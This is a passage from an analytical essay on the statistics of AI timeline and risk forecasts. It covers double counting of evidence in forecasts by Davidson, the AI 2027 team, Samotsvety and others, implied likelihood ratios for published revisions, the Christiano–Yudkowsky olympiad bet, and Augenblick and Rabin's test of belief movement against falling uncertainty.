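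His choice of 4.3% as the typical growth rate leaves some doubt about that. He writes that the rate would ideally be the average growth of the research efforts behind his starting number. He used the growth of all American research instead, and notes that this could combine a few big fields growing at 1% with many small ones growing at 8%. If the fields behind his 11 past achievements were small and growing at about 8%, his 1/300 already includes most of AI's growth, and the answer is closer to 5% than to 8%. A reader who suspects this can correct for it more precisely by changing the assumed growth rate than by shifting weight between versions.

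### The acceleration of world output

Roodman's growth model uses the acceleration of world output over 12,000 years as its data. The same acceleration is a main reason to believe the theory that more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people. A forecaster who starts from a probability based on the historical record and then raises it because the theory implies that AI would restart this feedback uses the acceleration twice.

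Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of another jump in growth, based on counting one jump in 15 doublings of output. Giving the theory a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the forecast to 43%. But if half of the theory's support, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the historical record, the remaining ratio is about 1.7 and the forecast is 30%. The other half could come from the ability of any number of people to use an idea, or from Kremer's comparison of isolated regions. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much of the theory's support is independent of the record.

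Davidson's own estimate of explosive growth mostly avoids this error. It multiplies the chance that advanced AI arrives by the chance that it causes explosive growth, and uses history to support the second number. The error can arise when readers combine this estimate with his AGI report, where he suggests that those who trust long-run growth models might raise their probability of AGI, since those models predict faster growth this century. If readers then use that higher probability in the growth calculation, their forecast of fast growth rests partly on a prediction of fast growth.

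One of the AGI prior's four reference classes is developments that transformed work and society, so the prior also contains some economic history already. The overlap is small because Davidson used that class only to set an upper limit of 1/130 on the yearly chance, and his central estimate of 1/300 is well below it.

### A speed-up used for the rate and the curve

The forecast behind *AI 2027* extended METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025. The forecasters set the current doubling time at 4.5 months. They also cited the recent speed-up to argue for a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal objected that a forecaster should estimate the long-term curve rather than start from the current rate, because the speed-up might be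 temporary.

Using the speed-up for both purposes can be consistent. If growth is accelerating, the current doubling time is shorter than the long-run average, and a forecaster should use the current one. But the forecast gave a steady exponential curve about as much weight as the accelerating one, and started both at 4.5 months. If growth is steady, the speed-up is either a temporary fluctuation, in which case 7 months is the better figure, or a lasting change to a faster rate. A lasting change explains the speed-up as well as the accelerating curve does, so the speed-up can't favour the accelerating curve over a lasting change.

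The table starts from the forecast's 15-minute horizon at 80% success and shows how long the horizon would take to reach ten working years, the level Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need. It leaves out any help AI gives to research.

| Explanation of the speed-up | Doubling time | Months to ten working years |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fluctuation | 7 months, constant | 114 |
| Lasting change to a faster rate | 4.5 months, constant | 73 |
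| Accelerating growth | 4.5 months, then 10% less each time | 37 |

The last two rows, weighted equally, average 55 months. Adding the first row with equal weight raises the average to 75 months, so leaving out the possibility of a fluctuation brings the date forward by about 20 months. The forecast partly allowed for a fluctuation, since its range for the current doubling time ran from 2.5 to 9 months.

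One of the forecasters' arguments for acceleration counted against it. They said that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training, citing rumours of a seven-month delay for GPT-4 and a one-month delay for xAI's Grok 3. But titotal noted that if release delays shrank, the models were further apart in time than their release dates. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 23 months apart. If their delays were seven months and one month, they finished training 29 months apart, and the doubling time over that period was about a quarter longer than the release dates imply. This assumes that the models could already do as well when training ended as at release, which titotal doubted. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

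Another critic, in an online exchange with the forecasters, accused them outright of double counting. The forecasters' model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, and the critic thought this alone could explain the speed-up in METR's data. The forecasters replied that the two effects are separate, because horizons could accelerate even if AI gave researchers no help. The causes are separate, but the same speed-up can't be full evidence for both.

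In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters base the case for acceleration on conceptual arguments, mainly the one about unlimited horizons. They now think they should have given the accelerating curve more than the 45% weight Lifland originally chose. This defence avoids double counting, because the arguments would be just as strong if METR had never measured a speed-up. But the arguments don't show how fast the curve should bend. METR (2026) warned that the group's model is highly sensitive to this and that there is little data on it.

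The response also reports that the accelerating curve fits past horizons much better once a bug in the code is fixed. The forecasters had not checked the fit before publishing, and wrote that they "got lucky". The fit is better evidence than if they had tuned the curve to produce it, but it is not fully independent, because the starting horizon and doubling time came from the end of the same series.

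Models released after April 2025 provide a fairer test because they weren't used to choose the curve. Their horizons kept growing quickly, which makes a temporary fluctuation less likely, but their results can't yet distinguish the other two explanations. After nine months, the steady curve predicts 2.0 doublings and the accelerating one 2.1. After eighteen months, the predictions are 4.0 and 4.8 doublings, a difference of less than a factor of two in the horizon. METR's interval for Mythos Preview alone covers more than a factor of six.

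### Forecasters who watched the same release

In the year after ChatGPT's release, Metaculus, Samotsvety and the AI Impacts survey all gave earlier dates for AGI. A reader who cites the three as separate confirmations may be counting one event three times. The increase in Samotsvety's probability of AGI by late 2042 implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If the other two sources moved by the same ratio, a reader who starts at 20% and multiplies in all three revisions reaches 70%. If all three were reacting only to ChatGPT, the ratio should be applied once, which gives 34%.

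The right figure is probably between those, because separate interpretations of the same release provide some information. If several careful forecasters agree that ChatGPT was important, a reader can be more confident that its likelihood ratio was 2 rather than 1, but their agreement doesn't make the ratio 8.

The easier Metaculus question moved most in the spring of 2022, while the median in the researchers' survey did not jump until 2023. If the researchers were catching up on earlier progress, a reader who had already taken that progress into account in 2022 would count it twice by shortening their timeline again in response to the survey.

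Forecasters also use each other's work. Some Samotsvety members gave substantial weight to priors like Davidson's, so the group's forecast is a poor independent check on his. Davidson took price and spending projections from Cotra, and both relied on the same ImageNet study of algorithmic progress, so a mistake in the projections or the study would affect both Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts.

*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* examined the table in which Karnofsky summarised the evidence for his forecasts. Six of the nine pieces linked in the table concerned analyses by his own organisation, Open Philanthropy, as he had acknowledged. The review described the table as a reasonable balance between being brief and being representative, but recommended that he state how much weight he gave each source. Without the weights, readers cannot tell whether he treated the six as one body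 of work or as six independent pieces of evidence.

A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that Cotra's was the only Open Philanthropy report to give a median of about thirty years. Davidson's 2021 prior implied a much later date, and a later report on compute and the speed of AI progress implied a much earlier one. This counts against the idea that the researchers were all repeating a house view. But their inputs still overlapped, and two forecasts can use the same faulty number and give very different dates.

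### Leaving evidence out

Forecasters trying to avoid double counting can make the opposite error and drop evidence that should count once. For example, Davidson's framework starts counting failures in 1956, but a forecaster could start in 2000, when brain-scale computing first became affordable, and ignore 44 years without AGI.

The later start barely matters with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but it matters much more under optimistic assumptions. At 1/50, it raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19%, and in Davidson's highest estimate based on research effort, from 15% to 25%. A high first-trial probability makes decades of failure surprising, and the later start removes most of that surprise.

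Starting in 2000 is reasonable for someone who believes that AGI was impossible on earlier computers. But the earlier failures still count against the possibility that AGI needs much less computation than a brain. A forecaster who is unsure can average the forecasts from both starting dates, as Davidson did with weights of 85% on 1956 and 15% on 2000.

Davidson's method of combining versions of the prior carries a related risk. A forecaster weighing yearly chances of 1/10 and 1/100 for the first trial might give 1/10 a low weight because AGI obviously did not arrive quickly. Davidson says they should not, because the next step automatically lowers that weight to account for the failures. The failures cut an initial weight of 50% on 1/10 to 17%. A forecaster who starts at 17% because of the failures and then counts them again ends up at 4%.

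Davidson partly relies on the failures himself when he argues against high first-trial probabilities because, by 2020, they would put too much weight on AGI being impossible. His argument can be defended as a judgement that someone could have made in 1956 about how to respond to 64 years of failure. It would be double counting only if knowing the actual outcome had shaped the judgement. He also says he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable final probability to adjust the inputs, which makes it harder to know what evidence the prior already contains.

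### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to give the prior a cut-off date. Davidson does this by imagining a person who went into isolation in 1956, although this person still gets yearly updates on effort and on the absence of AGI. Davidson admits that the ImageNet result he used to convert research into compute breaks his own rule, because it is a fact about how AI works. A reader who later updates on algorithmic progress should therefore leave out what that result already contributed. Forecasters also know what happened after the cut-off date, and this may influence which reference classes seem natural to them.

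Testing the method on other cases avoids some of this double counting. Davidson proposed listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying his framework to them, and checking whether its probabilities were accurate. That would test the framework on outcomes that were not used to set its inputs, provided the list was based on predictions made at the time.

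A written list that gives each piece of evidence one use is simple and helps other people find mistakes. For Davidson's report, the list might assign research growth to the number of trials, the lack of AGI to the update on failures, and expert surveys to a later adjustment. But items on the list can overlap. Growing investment in AI produces more researchers, larger training runs and better products, so a list with a separate item for each could still count the investment three times. Even so, critics could find the problems in the *AI 2027* forecast because its inputs and code were public, while double counting in an intuitive forecast may go unnoticed.

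When arguments overlap heavily, averaging their results is safer than multiplying their likelihood ratios. Davidson's yearly, research and compute versions give about 4%, 8% and 15%, and his average is about 8%. Relative to the yearly version, the other two imply likelihood ratios of about 2 and 4. Multiplying the yearly odds by both ratios would give a probability of 26%, even though the research and compute figures partly reflect the same boom.

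Averaging the probabilities from separate arguments underweights the evidence when the arguments are independent. If the prior is 1% and two unrelated findings each have a likelihood ratio of 10, each finding alone gives about 9%, and so does their average. Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the correct answer, about 50%. Choosing between averaging and multiplying therefore requires a judgement about how much evidence the arguments share.

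The weights in an average must also change as evidence arrives. Davidson imagines someone who is unsure whether a button makes a sound on half of all presses or never does, and gives each possibility 50%. If they never change the weights, they expect a 25% chance of a sound on every press, and therefore a 58% chance of at least one within three presses. But they are 50% sure that the button never makes a sound, so the chance can't exceed 50%. The correct figure is 44%, because each silent press should make them more confident that the button doesn't work. When Davidson combines his yearly version with a very optimistic compute version in equal parts, fixed weights give a 13% chance of AGI by 2036. Updating the weights on the failures up to 2020 lowers the chance to 8.3%.

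## How strong the evidence would have to be to justify each revision

A forecaster who avoids double-counting evidence can still adjust a forecast further than the evidence justifies. The implied likelihood ratio (posterior odds divided by prior odds) measures how strong the evidence would have to be to justify a change, so it can be used to compare forecasts about extinction, growth and AGI. The table ranks the main pairs of prior and posterior figures from the earlier sections by this ratio.

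| Forecast | Starting figure | Other figure | Implied ratio | What separates the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe this century | 0.01% (natural causes) | 10% (AI) | 1,100 | A different danger |
| MacAskill, this century is the most influential | 0.001% | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 | Informal arguments about the future |
| Davidson, explosive growth this century | 1% or less | 10% | 11 or more | Growth theory and forecasts of AI |
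| Tournament, extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3% (AI experts) | 8 | Two groups of people |
| Davidson, AGI by 2036 | 4.2% (counting years) | 15% (counting compute) | 4 | The definition of a trial |
| Cotra, transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3 | Two years of news and rethinking |
| Samotsvety, AGI by late 2042 | 32% | about 50% | 2 | Four months, including ChatGPT |
| Davidson, AGI by 2036 | 4.2% (counting years) | 8% (counting research) | 2 | The definition of a trial |
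| Cotra, transformative AI by 2050 | 50% | 60% | 1.5 | Two years of news and rethinking |
| Alexander, extinction by AI | 33% | 20–25% | 0.5–0.7 | The tournament's results |
| Tournament, natural plague by 2100 | 20% | 4–8% | 0.17–0.35 | Better medicine |

The forecasters who revisited their own earlier estimates (Cotra, Samotsvety and Alexander) all moved their odds by a factor of about 3 or less. Factors above 4 appear only where the starting figure is a very low prior or someone else's estimate. A factor of 3 is modest, about the weight MacAskill gave to a single randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05.

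### Where the ratio does not measure evidence

Ord's ratio of 1,100 is clearly invalid because his two figures describe different dangers. Cotra's ratio of 3 partly reflects an easier target, because she counted a less capable system as transformative in 2022 than in 2020. If she would have given the original target 25% in 2022 (an invented figure), the evidence and her rethinking would account for a ratio of 1.9, and the new definition for the rest.

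A group's median can move even when nobody changes their mind. If five forecasters give 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and the two lowest leave while the others keep their answers, the median rises from 30% to 50%, an implied ratio of 2.3. Eleven Samotsvety members answered in 2022 and eight in 2023, and half the tournament's experts dropped out before the end. Medians are also subject to sampling error. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the 95% interval for the median risk of extinction from all causes spanned a factor of two among superforecasters and three among domain experts. An implied ratio between two such groups is therefore rough.

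The tournament's ratio of 8 measures how far apart the two groups were. Both had access to the same arguments and news about AI, so the gap could come from their priors or from how they read the evidence. The ratio is also the strength of new evidence a superforecaster would need to reach the experts' forecast.

The table leaves out most of the Metaculus and AI Impacts revisions because they are given as median dates, and calculating a ratio requires probabilities for a fixed year. Moving a median from 2040 to 2030 implies a ratio of 3 if the old forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2030, but 19 if it gave a 5% chance.

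Five years without AGI would by themselves have cut Davidson's 8.0% probability of AGI by 2036 to 4.6%. Someone who gave 8% in 2021 and still gives 8% in 2026 has therefore in effect multiplied the odds by 1.8.

Changing a model can produce a ratio without any new observation, as with the ratios of 2 and 4 between Davidson's three ways of counting trials. A forecast can also stay the same when much of what it is based on changes, as in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. A ratio near 1 could therefore reflect weak evidence, or strong evidence cancelled out by a new model.

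### Ratios that forecasters stated themselves

Forecasters rarely publish the ratios they attach to particular results. Cotra calculated hers after revising her forecast, while Paul Christiano calculated his before the evidence arrived. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records his disagreement with Yudkowsky over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

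Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%, a ratio of 2.3. A bronze or silver medal, which he thought about 20% likely, would change neither probability. He planned a smaller revision if AI won gold in only some of the four years and still could not solve the hardest problems.

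For a gold medal with an 8% chance to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, he must have given the medal a 12.8% chance if transformative AI arrives by then and a 6.4% chance if it doesn't. Four years without a gold medal should then have lowered his probability from 25% to 23.7%, a change too small for most people to bother making.

He also proposed a ratio for judging the two forecasters. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, so a win would give him one bit of credit. An observer who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Without a medal, Christiano would gain a factor of only 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

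A commenter thought the factor of 2 was far too strong and suggested 1.05, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He said the bet compared what two people had concluded from a few hours of thought, while the interesting question was whose model of AI was right. Both positions are defensible, because the factor of 2 is correct for the two stated probabilities but should shrink towards 1 if those probabilities are a poor guide to the views behind them.

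A commenter who had sat on the jury of another mathematics contest made a more damaging criticism of the ratio for transformative AI. Standard software could already handle most olympiad geometry problems once someone had translated them into algebra, and some years' papers contain several such problems. The commenter estimated that a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 paper, enough for gold, without being anywhere near able to solve the hardest problem. If a program like that could win gold, then gold would be almost as likely if transformative AI is far off as if it is near, and the ratio would be close to 1.

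*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues more generally that people can produce a useful likelihood ratio only if they can picture in detail what the world would look like under each hypothesis. Putting the results of unexamined thinking into Bayesian terms does not settle a disagreement. Christiano's estimate of 12.8% for "transformative AI by 2040" is an average over very different worlds. Still, his critics could attack the estimate only because he had published it. They have much less to criticize when someone waits for the result and then reports feeling more worried.

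After the gold-standard results of July 2025, Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. By then, one reader had remarked that they had lost track of the models that produced the disagreement.

### How far a surprise can move a forecast

Christiano's 8% also limits how much the medal could have changed any of his other beliefs. Let q be the probability that a person gave to a piece of evidence before seeing it. Bayes' theorem can be written as

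probability of the hypothesis afterwards = probability before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) / q.

The term in brackets can't exceed 1, so the evidence can multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1/q. If someone gave a result a 50% chance, seeing it can at most double the probability they give any hypothesis. Odds can rise by more. If a hypothesis goes from 40% to 80%, its probability doubles but its odds rise sixfold.

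This ceiling is easier to use than a likelihood ratio because forecasters often publish q. Several published it for an olympiad gold medal by 2025, though with slightly different conditions. The tournament figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Forecaster | Probability given to gold by 2025 | Most it could multiply another probability |
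|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2.3% | 43 |
| Christiano | 8% | 12.5 |
| Tournament experts (median) | 8.6% | 12 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 6 |
| Prediction market Manifold, early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | 1.7, then 2.5 |

The medal could therefore have been a very large update for a superforecaster and only a small one for someone who had trusted the market. Forecasters don't have to update as far as the ceiling, though. Christiano's ceiling would have let his 25% rise to 100%, but he planned to stop at 40% because he thought the medal was unlikely even if transformative AI was coming soon. A superforecaster who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI could have gone as high as 16.5%, but only by assuming that AI wins an olympiad gold medal by 2025 in every world where it destroys humanity. If the medal were only twice as likely in those worlds as in others, the estimate would rise to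 about 0.76%.

The published revisions since July 2025 are much closer to that end of the range. The median for the harder Metaculus question and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel both stayed at the late dates given above, and Greenblatt, reviewing 2025 shortly after the medal, gave more weight to the length of software tasks. Forecasters who had expected the medal could reasonably keep their timelines. This is harder to defend for the superforecasters, who had given the medal a 2.3% chance and should at least doubt their model of AI progress and the timelines that depend on it.

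By the same rule, a forecaster who multiplies a probability by some factor must have thought beforehand that the evidence had a probability of at most one over that factor. Samotsvety's move from 32% to 50% is a factor of 1.6, so members could have made it after something they thought 60% likely. Cotra's move from 15% to 35% is a factor of 2.3, which is too large for any single result she thought 50% likely. Two independent results of that kind would have a joint probability of 25% and could multiply her figure by up to 4. But most of her change came from rethinking, and the limit applies only to someone who had already worked out everything that followed from what they knew.

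### Movement and uncertainty

The ceiling tests a single revision. Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019) offers a way to test a whole series of revisions without knowing the evidence behind them. The test puts into numbers the rule Carlsmith applied to AI risk, that today's probability should equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities.

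The movement of a forecast is the sum of the squared changes in its probability, p. Its uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives. For one step from p to a new probability p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1) × (p − p′). Since p′ must equal p on average, this difference is zero on average.

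Their example is someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both land heads. The estimate starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

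The four sequences of tosses are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses remove. Someone who repeatedly moves more than this is overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before, while someone who moves less is underreacting or clinging to an early opinion.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 volunteers who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, while prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by close to the justified amount. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler reported, from an experiment and from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. AI forecasts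 seem to show both. The forecast for the easier Metaculus question drifted later by 15 years in a period with little news, while the tournament's participants mostly kept their estimates after GPT-4.

The test is hard to run on AI timelines because most long series consist of dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that even an erratic sequence of expected values cannot be judged improbable for a rational person without knowing how uncertain that person was at the time. A forecast that moves back and forth between 2030 and 2050 could be sensible for someone with a wide enough range. Testing Metaculus medians this way would require the spread of the forecast at each date.

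One AI series with both probabilities and an outcome is the Manifold market on the olympiad medal. Readers' comments under Christiano's post record some of its prices: 58%, then 40% after one commenter bet against it, then 93% when OpenAI announced its result. The market later resolved yes. The movement across those changes was 0.32 and the initial uncertainty was 0.24, so the market moved about 30% more than a rational forecaster would on average. This is weak evidence of overreaction, because people mentioned those prices because they had just changed, and one of the changes was a single person's trade. Even for a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin think the movement would have to exceed roughly 1.3 before a single series is suspicious at the usual 5% level.

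The next best data are the revisions by Cotra and Samotsvety, the only repeated forecasts in the table that give probabilities for fixed dates.

| Revision | Movement | Change in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, by 2036 (15% to 35%) | 0.040 | +0.100 |
| Cotra, by 2050 (50% to 60%) | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| Samotsvety, by late 2042 (32% to 50%) | 0.032 | +0.032 |
| Samotsvety, by 2100 (73% to 81%) | 0.006 | −0.043 |
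| Total | 0.089 | +0.079 |

Uncertainty rose across these revisions, though on average it should fall by as much as beliefs move. In a large sample that would be a warning sign, but Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the test until total movement reaches at least 3, more than thirty times the total here. The revisions also draw on overlapping evidence, since both forecasters were watching the same few years of AI, and published updates are a biased sample because people are more likely to publish one when they have changed their minds.

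Such a pattern is also likely in a short record because a forecast declines slowly in quiet years and jumps at breakthroughs. When Davidson's 8.0% falls to 4.6%, uncertainty drops by 0.030 while movement is only about 0.001. Rare upward jumps make up the difference by adding movement and temporarily raising uncertainty. A sample of jumps will therefore look like overreaction, and a sample of quiet years will look like sluggishness. For the same reason, Augenblick and Rabin show that a single series can never prove that someone moved too little.

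*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* proposes also checking whether a forecast's change on one day predicts its change the next day. Its author admits to updating slowly on questions they seldom look at, and to moving towards the crowd when they return. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of 100 series, this kind of check detected underreaction 14% of the time, compared with 63% for their own test. It may do better with errors that people correct the next day.

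Neither method is good at detecting a wrong base rate. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who updated correctly but started from a probability of 60% when it should have been 50%, and their test flagged these people about as rarely as people who made no mistake. A forecaster who starts from the wrong reference class and then updates correctly will usually pass.
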